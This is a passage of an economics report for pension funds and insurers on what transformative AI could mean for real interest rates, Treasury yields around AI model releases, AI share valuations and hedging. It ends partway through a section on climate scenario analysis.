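There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects saving and investment, because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues instead use evidence from people whose own expected lifespan changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment in the same country, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. People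 who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, though they can't show how much a country's interest rate would change. Evidence from the Cold War is less helpful. The original post says that people who saw a greater risk of nuclear war saved less. The later paper reports the opposite in American surveys and only a suggestive link between perceived risk and lower saving across 19 richer countries.

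The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers real interest rates, unlike the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that consumption halves but safe bonds still pay. At θ = 1, a dollar would then be worth twice as much to the survivors, so people would save for that possibility and the real rate would fall by about 2 points. The same chance of extinction would raise it by about as much. An investor who expects AI to cause wars or pandemics, but not to kill everyone, should therefore expect lower safe rates. Chen's 2026 model uses this effect to explain why AI progress might raise share prices.

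The Malawi results also suggest that if AI extended lives, people might save more and so push interest rates down, which would be difficult for pension funds.

### Borrowers and central banks

The models so far mostly concern savers, but companies that borrow to build data centres and buy machines also affect the rate. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes a disagreement inside the Federal Reserve about this effect on the natural rate, or r\*, the short-term real interest rate that economists expect once temporary disturbances have passed.

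Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest. He argues that companies will want more capital, and that households may save less because they expect their wages to grow faster. For these reasons, he modestly raised his long-term estimate of the rate in 2025. Lukasz Rachel, an economist who has modelled global saving and investment, also expects a productivity boom from AI to raise the natural rate by increasing demand for capital.

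Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh and former governor Stephen Miran, by contrast, argue that AI will let the economy produce more at lower cost, so the Fed can hold interest rates lower without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch read this argument as implying a lower natural rate.

Warsh and Miran's argument fits the next few years better than the next thirty. A central bank can keep rates low while new capacity holds prices down. Over decades, the real rate depends on how much people want to save and how much companies want to invest, and cheaper production doesn't by itself reduce either. If AI makes new machines more profitable, companies should want to borrow more.

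Even that is not certain. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2007 model by Raj Chetty in which good news about future productivity leads companies to postpone investments they can't reverse. A company might delay building a factory this year if it expected AI to design a much better one in three years. The rush to build data centres suggests AI companies are not waiting, but they are only part of the economy.

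Barr's other argument, about households, depends on whether AI raises wages. If it does, workers can afford to save less, and rates rise. If AI threatens their jobs instead, they save more, as in Maresca's second model, and rates could fall. Bond yields and estimates of the natural rate have tended to fall around releases of new AI models, although economists disagree about why.

### Whose spending grows?

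Whether interest rates rise or fall depends mainly on whether the people who hold safe bonds expect to be richer or poorer. If AI raises most people's incomes, as earlier technologies eventually did, it should raise real rates. The cross-country evidence supports this for ordinary changes in growth, but it applies less the more completely AI replaces labour, because wages and growth moved together for most of the period it covers.

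For a pension fund, the gap between the models is enormous. This table values the 22-year example pension at a single real rate from each one:

| Case | Real rate | Value of the pension |
|---|---|---|
| Maresca's second model, after AI raises growth to 11% | about 0% | 22.0 |
| Ramsey rule, growth of 2% | 3% | 15.9 |
| Maresca's first model, no race (30-year rate, Cotra forecast) | 7.21% | 10.9 |
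| Maresca's first model, race (30-year rate, Cotra forecast) | 12.22% | 7.5 |
| Ramsey rule, certain growth of 30% | 31% | 3.2 |

Real rates can fall below zero, although Blockworks reports Maresca as saying that the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, according to the original post by Chow and colleagues. At that rate, the example pension would be worth 29.4, more than the sum of its 22 payments.

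Whichever model is right, inflation-linked bonds can hedge the payments an institution already expects to make, but not the extra payments if people live longer than assumed. A fund that counts on higher rates to offset those extra payments is relying on AI to enrich the ordinary savers who buy safe bonds. If AI instead added five years to the example pension and pushed the real rate to zero, the pension would be worth 27, 53% more than the original 17.66.

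## Do bond yields reflect expectations of transformative AI?

Real interest rates on US government bonds are high by recent standards, but far below the level the Ramsey rule would imply if investors were sure of explosive growth. The yield on the 30-year TIPS, a Treasury bond whose payments rise with inflation, reached about 3% in mid-2026, the highest since the Treasury brought the bond back in 2010. Ordinary 30-year yields kept rising and passed 5.61% on 29 September, the highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). If investors expected inflation to average 2.5%, that yield would give them an expected real return of about 3.1% a year.

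Basil Halperin, who developed the interest-rate argument with Chow and Mazlish, judged in March 2026 that real yields at such levels did not show that investors expected explosive growth soon. The yields could still reflect a modest chance of it, since a 10% chance over 30 years would raise them by at most about 0.35 percentage points.

Investors also had ordinary reasons to demand higher yields. BNN Bloomberg's *Global bond selloff deepens, as U.S. 30-year yields hit highest since 2004* (2026) attributes the September rise to worries that expensive energy, resilient growth and more government spending would keep inflation high. The level of yields reflects all these influences, so economists have instead looked at how yields move when AI news comes out.

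### Yields around AI releases

The main evidence comes from an event study by Andrews and Farboodi, which compares price movements around dated news with movements at other times. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major new model, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

Long-term Treasury yields fell around these model releases, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is plausible because outside experts often see models early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

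To test whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and checked how often the fake dates showed an equally large movement. They also kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for the possibility that one lab's release prompts another's, but it leaves only 22 usable dates.

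Both tests used windows of 15 and 30 trading days either side of a release. Some of the many maturities were bound to look unusual by chance, so each combination of test and window has a single p-value corrected for this. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no connection with yields.

They then sorted the releases by how forecasters reacted. On Metaculus, people predict when someone will announce a general AI system, one that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median prediction moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

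| Releases | Fake dates, 15 days | Fake dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for releases that brought forecasts forward, and there is none for the others. Yields also tended to fall more when the predicted date moved earlier by more. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation over the shorter window was 0.61, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Over the longer window, Andrews and Farboodi could not distinguish the relationship from chance.

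If the real rate fell by ten basis points, the example pension would cost about 1% more, the same increase as if the pensioner lived three or four months longer.

### How solid is the pattern?

With thirty AI model releases in 38 months, few days are far enough from a release to serve as a comparison. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so the average trading day that year fell inside about four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the releases around it, but this fully separates the releases' effects only if every release has the same effect.

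Other news could also explain the fall in yields. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, and investors often buy government bonds when banks fail. Andrews and Farboodi get similar results when they leave out any single date. When they leave out two or three, yields still fall around the 17 releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. At long maturities, the result for those releases holds when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It also holds when they draw the fake dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions.

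Christensen and Rudebusch object that windows this long pick up too much unrelated news. They use three days around each release, arguing that investors with money at stake react quickly. They also corrected one date, moving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024. Around 26 releases up to September 2025, the ten-year TIPS yield still fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day inside the windows, and it rose by 0.19 a day outside them. The drop is only marginally significant, but it makes it unlikely that long windows explain the whole pattern.

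A harder problem is that the result depends on which releases are counted. Nearly all the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were of closed models, whose makers don't publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases but rose by 11 to 15 around the open ones. The average effect across all the releases was close to zero.

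At the midpoint of each range, closed releases would have lowered 30-year yields by a total of 3.7 percentage points and open releases would have raised them by 3.0, for a net fall of 0.7. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. Its p-values range from 0.04 to 0.08, and in several of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is more robust.

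Björkegren's results also differ from Andrews and Farboodi's on forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi did find a difference, which remained but became less significant when they added Meta's and DeepSeek's open models to their sample, for a total of 44 dates.

If investors cared only about what AI can do, free and paid models with similar abilities should move yields in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead a wider range of firms to invest and borrow, or that investors care about who collects the gains. The second idea would fit theories in which yields depend on whether AI enriches ordinary savers or mainly the owners of AI companies, but nobody has tested it directly.

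### Why would good AI news lower yields?

On the standard theory, news that AI is arriving sooner should raise yields, whether investors expect growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average AI model release instead lowered real forward rates more than ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points, compared with other dates. They use the theory to infer how investors' beliefs must have changed if it is right. The Ramsey rule multiplies expected consumption growth by θ, so at θ = 2 that growth would have to fall by 0.098/2 = 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, the yearly probability investors assign to an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, would have to fall by 0.098 percentage points.

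Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would also lower rates, and because that uncertainty compounds over time, rates should fall most at the longest horizons. But Andrews and Farboodi found roughly the same fall at every horizon beyond ten years.

Over 30 releases, these small changes would have added up to a 1.47-point drop in expected growth, or a 2.93-point drop in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over 30 years, unless news between releases pushed it back up. Few investors can have believed that before ChatGPT came out. Andrews and Farboodi consider their model's assumptions implausibly strict and look for other explanations.

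Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries can also show that a change in the chance of extreme outcomes was not the only cause of the price gains. Extreme outcomes would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in their probability alone would leave the ratio of the bonds' prices unchanged. But at long maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also lowered their expectations of long-run inflation.

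Faster growth can coincide with lower yields if the savers who hold safe bonds expect to lose from AI, as in Maresca's model, or if wealthy households save most of their gains, as in Caballero's. Neither model explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases did not really disappoint investors. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. This evidence is thin because almost all of the movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the probability settled above 95%.

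### Does AI make government debt safer?

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig, proposes another explanation: AI-driven growth would make the US government a safer borrower. The German development bank KfW (2026) describes a ten-year Treasury as in effect a claim on the government's future solvency, which depends on its revenue.

Tax revenue rises with the economy, but Medicare and Medicaid spending depends more on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets much of the rest. Kung and Paron cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The office also estimates that growth half a percentage point a year faster would hold federal debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, instead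 of 172%.

Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US government default. The cost of five-year cover barely moved around AI releases, even though five-year bond yields fell. Inflation could also reduce the real value of government debt, so investors might worry about Treasuries without expecting a formal default. But relief about inflation should mainly lower yields on ordinary Treasuries, and yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell as well.

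The government could also gain less than the growth figures imply. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists factors that would reduce the gain, including longer lives, support for displaced workers and a shift of income from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Longer lives would hurt a pension fund in two ways, because its members would draw pensions for longer and the government whose bonds it holds would have more old people to support. Kung and Paron add that Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

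Even without AI, Treasury yields are an imperfect measure of the safe interest rate. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that investors pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries than they used to, while the Federal Reserve and regulators still treat them as safe. Part of a high yield may therefore compensate investors for risk.

### The unexplained rise in the natural rate

Yields have risen over the decade as a whole, even though they fell around AI releases. To explain the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch estimated the natural rate from bond prices. Their models remove the term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, which leaves the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Across four models, this estimate of the natural rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points between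 its low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes that happened within three-day windows around each kind of news:

| Days counted | Average change in the natural rate |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points |
| Around 52 budget and political events | +23 |
| Around 26 AI releases | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 |

Budget news explains about a fifth of the rise, and the other two kinds of news are associated with a fall. If the windows barely overlap, the natural rate must have risen by a total of about 1.4 points over the remaining days.

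Christensen and Rudebusch included Federal Reserve meetings because, before the pandemic, nearly all of the long decline in US interest rates happened in the three days around each meeting. Investors might therefore have waited for the Federal Reserve's view before acting on news about AI or deficits, in which case the rise in rates would appear around its meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch found no such pattern and call the rise a puzzle.

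Their figures also suggest that the fall around AI releases has more than one cause. The five-year TIPS rate starting five years ahead, which covers the same period as their natural rate, fell by about 63 basis points in total on the days around those releases. Lower expected short-term rates account for 28 basis points, so more than half of the fall came from a drop in the premiums investors demand. Safer government debt could explain lower premiums, but Christensen and Rudebusch point out that it would not lower the natural rate.

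AI could still have raised the natural rate outside the release windows. Investors may learn more about AI's economic effects from company earnings or from watching firms adopt it than from model releases, and an event study of releases would miss this gradual learning. The sample also ends in September 2025, just as AI companies began to borrow far more.

### Does AI borrowing push yields up?

AI could also raise yields without changing long-term expectations, because building data centres takes money now. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory, who put capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, rising to close to $1 trillion the next year, and compared it to a federal stimulus package. Companies finance part of this spending by selling bonds, which leaves the buyers with less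 money for Treasuries.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that AI companies' borrowing affects Treasury yields most when investors see the companies' bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries. Some investors may see them that way, since the highest-rated AI companies pay only slightly more than the government to borrow. But that gap has widened for many large cloud companies since they increased their borrowing in autumn 2025, and the wider it gets, the less their bonds compete with Treasuries.

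In Christensen and Rudebusch's budget figures, ten-year yields rose by a total of 65 basis points around budget news while projected federal debt rose by about 20% of GDP, or roughly 3 basis points for each 1%. At that rate, if AI companies borrowed an extra 1% of GDP every year for five years, and investors treated their bonds like Treasuries, yields might rise by 15 basis points, much less than they have risen since 2020. In *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*, the bond manager PIMCO also considers the effect overstated and attributes the 2026 rise in long yields mainly to changed expectations of Federal Reserve policy.

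A stock market sell-off on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, offered a test. Investors sold technology shares because they feared that Democratic gains would slow data-centre construction. *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq was down 5% and the S&P 500 3.9% by early afternoon. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $3 trillion.

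Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that if AI borrowing had been keeping long yields high, they should have fallen when the sell-off raised the prospect of fewer data centres. But the ten-year interest rate starting ten years ahead did not fall that week. Brooks concludes that long yields are high because investors want compensation for growing government debt. He adds that companies are borrowing far less, relative to what they save, than during the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

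The sell-off is good evidence that AI borrowing is not the main cause, but weaker evidence that deficits are. The election that alarmed technology investors could also have changed their expectations of taxes and spending. On 6 November, official figures showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs, against a forecast of 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by five basis points. Brooks's preferred measure also leaves out the next ten years, when much of the data-centre borrowing would happen. If good AI news lowers yields for other reasons, bad AI news might raise them and hide the effect of less borrowing.

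### What an actuary can learn from a yield

An actuary can work out what fixed payments cost without knowing why yields are high. Inflation-linked bonds bought to match those payments will cover them whatever caused the yield to rise, as long as the government pays in full.

The reason yields rise matters when the payments a fund has promised can also change. Suppose a 35-year-old member will retire at 65 on a final-salary pension, currently projected to pay 1 a year after inflation for 22 years. That pension is worth 9.75 today at a real rate of 2% and 6.57 at 3%, a fall of 33%. But if the rate rose because AI is making the economy grow faster, pay might also grow one percentage point a year faster. The pension would then be 35% larger and worth 8.85 today, only 9% less than at the 2% rate. A fund that used the higher yield but didn't raise its pay assumption would understate the pension's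 cost by about a quarter.

Each explanation for a higher real yield therefore calls for a different response, and some would leave other traces that an actuary could check:

| Cause of a higher real yield | Other signs to look for | What the fund should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect faster growth | Forecasters raise their long-run growth estimates | Pay growth, and lifespans if AI is also improving medicine |
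| AI companies are borrowing heavily | Yields fall when building plans shrink | Little beyond the years of the building boom |
| Government debt looks riskier | Treasury yields rise relative to other safe rates | Whether Treasuries are safe enough to back its pensions |
| Investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high | Short-term yields rise more than distant forward rates | Nothing in its long-term assumptions |
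| Investors fear extinction | Few that an actuary could separate from the others | Nothing, since pensions fall due only if members survive |

An actuary can't infer a probability of transformative AI from the yield. If the real yield on a 30-year bond rose by one percentage point solely because of deficits, the chance investors give to transformative AI need not have changed. If AI alone caused the rise, the chance they give to the bond's payment becoming worthless could have risen from zero to about 26%. It could have risen further if something else, such as extra saving by workers who fear for their jobs, was pulling yields down at the same time.

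The studies of AI releases are more useful for deciding how to hedge. Yields have tended to fall when leading labs released closed models, so progress in AI could lower interest rates while also lengthening lives, and both would make pensions more expensive. The evidence covers only three years and the movements were modest, but it is a reason not to leave pensions unmatched in the hope that AI will raise rates. Holding bonds that match its expected payments would protect a fund against a fall in rates, but only for payments due within about 30 years, when the longest TIPS on sale today mature. Most of a 25-year-old member's pension would fall due after that.

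## What do share prices say, and can AI shares serve as a hedge?

Shares never mature, so their prices depend on profits far beyond the 30 years that inflation-linked Treasuries cover. But share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, because payments to shareholders aren't fixed in advance as a bond's are. To value a share, investors must estimate how much profit the economy will generate, how much of it today's listed companies will collect, and what discount rate to apply.

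### How faster growth can leave a price unchanged

If a company will pay a dividend of D next year, its dividends then grow at a rate g, and investors discount them at a rate r, the share is worth:

P = D / (r − g)

A share with a dividend of 4, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 6% has a price of 100. If AI raises expected growth to 3% and nothing else changes, the price rises to 133. But under the Ramsey rule with θ = 1, an extra point of growth also adds a point to the discount rate, so the price stays at 4/(7% − 3%) = 100. At θ = 2, the discount rate rises to 8% and the price falls to 80. If rates rose by only 0.53 points, the average in Chow and colleagues' cross-country estimates, the price would be 113.

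The price could also fall because new companies and customers get all the gains. Suppose the economy grows a percentage point faster and the discount rate rises to 7%, but the listed company's dividends still grow 2% a year. Its shares are then worth 80.

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) shows how much the revenue needed to justify AI companies' valuations depends on the discount rate and the share of revenue that becomes free cash. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. At a discount rate of 15%, and with 25% of revenue eventually becoming free cash, the two companies would need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years to justify those valuations. At a discount rate of 10%, and with 40% of revenue becoming free cash, they would need $733 billion, about a quarter as much.

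### What AI investment implies about growth

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from technology companies' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts made early in 2026 put their total for that year at $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. By August 2026, analysts expected the large US cloud companies to invest about $800 billion that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

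Companies lose money on such spending unless AI equipment has become much more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so spending of $155 billion maintained a stock of $620 billion before the boom. In their model, the most profitable stock rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor M, companies expand the stock to 620 × M in the first year, then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Their total spending over four years is:

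620 × (1.75M − 0.75)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and expected spending for 2024–27 gives M ≈ 2.7. AI accounts for only about 3% of output at the start, so a jump of that size adds 5.4% to GDP by 2030. That is still about eight times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate.

The model then allows for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance:

| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
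|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

Only the top row is based on investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so a fund should not treat the table's probabilities as a market forecast.

For the years after 2030, the method uses share prices, which brings back the problem of the discount rate. Dividends on the S&P 500 index of large US companies were 1.06% of share prices in May 2026. If the real discount rate is about 8%, investors must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year, which would require a 4% chance of another jump each year. But the 8% includes an assumed reward of 5 percentage points for the risk of owning shares. If that reward were 3 points, the yearly chance would be below 3%. The method also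 attributes all the market's expected growth to AI.

The range of outcomes widens with time. By 2050, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP if neither early jump happens, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 5% to 58%. If both happen, it adds an average of 231%, with a range of 58% to 440%.

The same paper also calculates asset returns. With moderate risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises from 3.63% to at most 4.18%. The extra return on shares rises from 0.39 percentage points to between 0.42 and 3.53, depending on how much of the economy AI takes over. Yet a claim on all the economy's future consumption, which stands in for the share market, is priced at 49.5 times a year's consumption in every case, including the one without AI, because higher discount rates exactly cancel the faster growth, as in the example at θ = 1.

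Investment data reflect what managers believe, and many managers can make the same mistake at once. Wachter and Wachter cite the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that didn't come. They also note that rivals who each hope to win the whole market will collectively build too much. They write that if the boom fails, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

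### Paying extra for insurance

In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI makes investors richer, so AI shares pay most when investors need money least, and investors demand a higher return for holding them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) instead assumes that AI enriches its owners and makes the typical investor poorer, so AI shares work like insurance and investors accept a lower return.

In Chen's main example, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to it as before. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by 20%. Even a small chance of this event makes AI shares much more expensive:

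| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0%, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction lowers the prices because nobody would be left to collect the insurance.

The insurance is costly. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, an investor pays twice as much for a dollar of dividends from AI shares as from other shares, so AI shares return nearly four percentage points less in every year without a singularity.

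There is little evidence that investors pay for this insurance. The technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen's paper acknowledges that part of the gap reflects faster profit growth.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, discloses that AI agents, working from a short outline and a set of automated tests, generated everything in the paper except the preface and most of one appendix. Chen also admits that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, and that the testing agents missed the error. The share valuations don't rely on that proposition, and the paper's formula reproduces the price of 13.3 for other shares.

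### The part of AI that nobody can buy

In Chen's model, households can't buy a stake in all the capital that gains from AI, because founders and early investors hold much of it privately. With such a stake, households could insure themselves fully, and most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear.

Suppose households consume 70 units out of 100 and AI owners consume the other 30. After the singularity in the main example, total consumption is 150, of which households get 52.5 and owners 97.5. Listed AI shares give households a claim on only part of the owners' gain.

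More of this capital has since come onto the market. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing in November, and that SpaceX, which plans to put AI data centres in orbit, raised $75 billion in June. But Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, so the public bought well under a tenth of the company. Peterson notes that OpenAI was still negotiating private funding in October.

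Unlike households, large pension and sovereign funds can buy stakes in private companies. But they can't invest in companies that don't exist yet, and those companies may receive much of the gain from AI.

### How far AI shares could fall first

Early investors in a technology can lose heavily even if it goes on to transform the economy. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, though railways went on to reshape the country. Wachter and Wachter point out that the United States railway network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and that output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

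The internet boom ended in a similar way. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Even Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, so choosing the right company was no protection. After a 78% fall, a price has to rise to about 4.5 times its low to recover. A fund that had to sell shares in the meantime to pay pensions would own fewer when the recovery came.

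AI shares can fall just as abruptly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). However, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that AI shares had begun to recover by December.

### The Citrini essay

Shares can also fall because investors expect AI to succeed. On 22 February 2026, the research firm Citrini published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, quoted on OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the scenario: AI agents replace office workers, who stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment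 reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38%, while the gains from AI go to the owners of computing power.

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% the next day, and shares in some of the companies that the scenario threatened fell much further. *Stock Market Update*, from the financial news service Briefing.com, records falls of 7.2% for American Express, 8.8% for the lender Capital One and 8.9% for the private equity firm KKR. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction".

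The essay was not the only cause. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) also mentions President Trump's decision to raise a new tariff from 10% to 15%. For some time, investors had already been selling shares in companies they expected AI to harm. The S&P 500 had fallen 1.6% on 12 February amid the same worries, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026).

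The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that advertised software jobs were up 11% on the year and that businesses adopt new technology gradually. It also argued that the collapse in demand Citrini described would require wages to vanish and the owners of AI to spend none of their profits. These are good reasons to doubt the 2028 date, but weaker reasons to rule out a slower version in which the owners save most of their gains, as wealthy households do in Caballero's model.

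As the episode illustrates, a fund with a broad portfolio of shares owns companies AI might ruin as well as those it might enrich. Bond prices rose as shares fell that day, according to The Edge Singapore. That fits the tendency of yields to fall around AI releases, but a single day that also brought tariff news is weak evidence.

### What would each institution be hedging?

A pension fund could use AI shares to offset lost contributions. In the rapid AI scenario that Karger and colleagues put to economists, the share of adults in or seeking work falls by about an eighth by 2050. If a fund's annual contributions equal 4% of its assets and fall by the same proportion, the shortfall is 0.5% of assets a year. If the fund held 10% of its assets in AI shares and they doubled in price, the gain would cover that shortfall for about 20 years.

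AI shares are a poor hedge against longer lives. Five extra years of life raise the cost of the example pension by 17%. If a fully funded plan held 10% of its assets in AI shares, those shares would have to reach 2.7 times their starting value to cover the increase. If they halved first, they would have to rise to 5.4 times their low. They might not rise at all. Peterson explains that an AI company whose model helped discover a life-extending drug could earn royalties on it or only the ordinary fee for using the model. Competition between drug makers, or price controls, could pass most of the benefit to patients, while the pension fund would still have to pay pensions for longer.

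AI shares suit a life insurer even less. An annuity insurer owes fixed payments mostly to retired people, so it has little exposure to wages. On Chen's theory, it would pay extra for insurance that workers need and it doesn't. It would also have to hold capital against a fall in the shares, and Solvency II's standard formula doesn't reduce that requirement to reflect the possibility that AI shares might rise when lifespans do. If AI shares made up 10% of its assets and halved, the loss would be 5% of assets, not far below the 7% that the Solvency II longevity stress adds to the example pension.

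A sovereign wealth fund has the strongest case for owning AI shares. It invests for citizens who might lose wages to AI, so its position is close to that of the household in Chen's model, and it has no fixed pensions to pay while it waits for prices to recover. It would still need to limit the holding, and regulators have already warned institutions about how concentrated their AI investments are. If AI shares made up 15% of the fund and halved in value, the fund would shrink by 7.5%. A government allowed to spend 3% of the fund each year would then have 7.5% less to spend from it, possibly in the same year that a technology slump reduced tax revenue.

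## What has climate scenario analysis taught these institutions?

Institutions can't use bond yields and share prices to judge how likely transformative AI is, so those that want to prepare for it need scenarios of what might happen. Funds and insurers already use scenarios for climate change, another worldwide change with no precedent in the records actuaries use. Their experience has been mixed. The scenario results have depended heavily on one disputed formula, and there is little evidence that they changed discount rates, mortality tables or investments.

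### From emissions to a pension

A climate scenario starts with a path for greenhouse gas emissions, which depends on what governments do. Many institutions use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors. Governments act early in its Net Zero 2050 scenario and late in Delayed Transition, while in Current Policies they do no more than they do now. Modellers usually represent policy as a price on carbon. NGFS (2024) estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require a price of about $300 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2035.

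A climate model then converts emissions into warming. In the simplest version, C/C₀ is the concentration of carbon dioxide relative to its pre-industrial level, S is the warming that a doubling would eventually cause, and:

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

The UN's climate science panel puts climate sensitivity (S), the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, according to *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the UK actuaries' professional body and the University of Exeter.

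Next, a damage function turns warming into lost output. If T is the warming in degrees and D is the share of GDP lost, a common form is:

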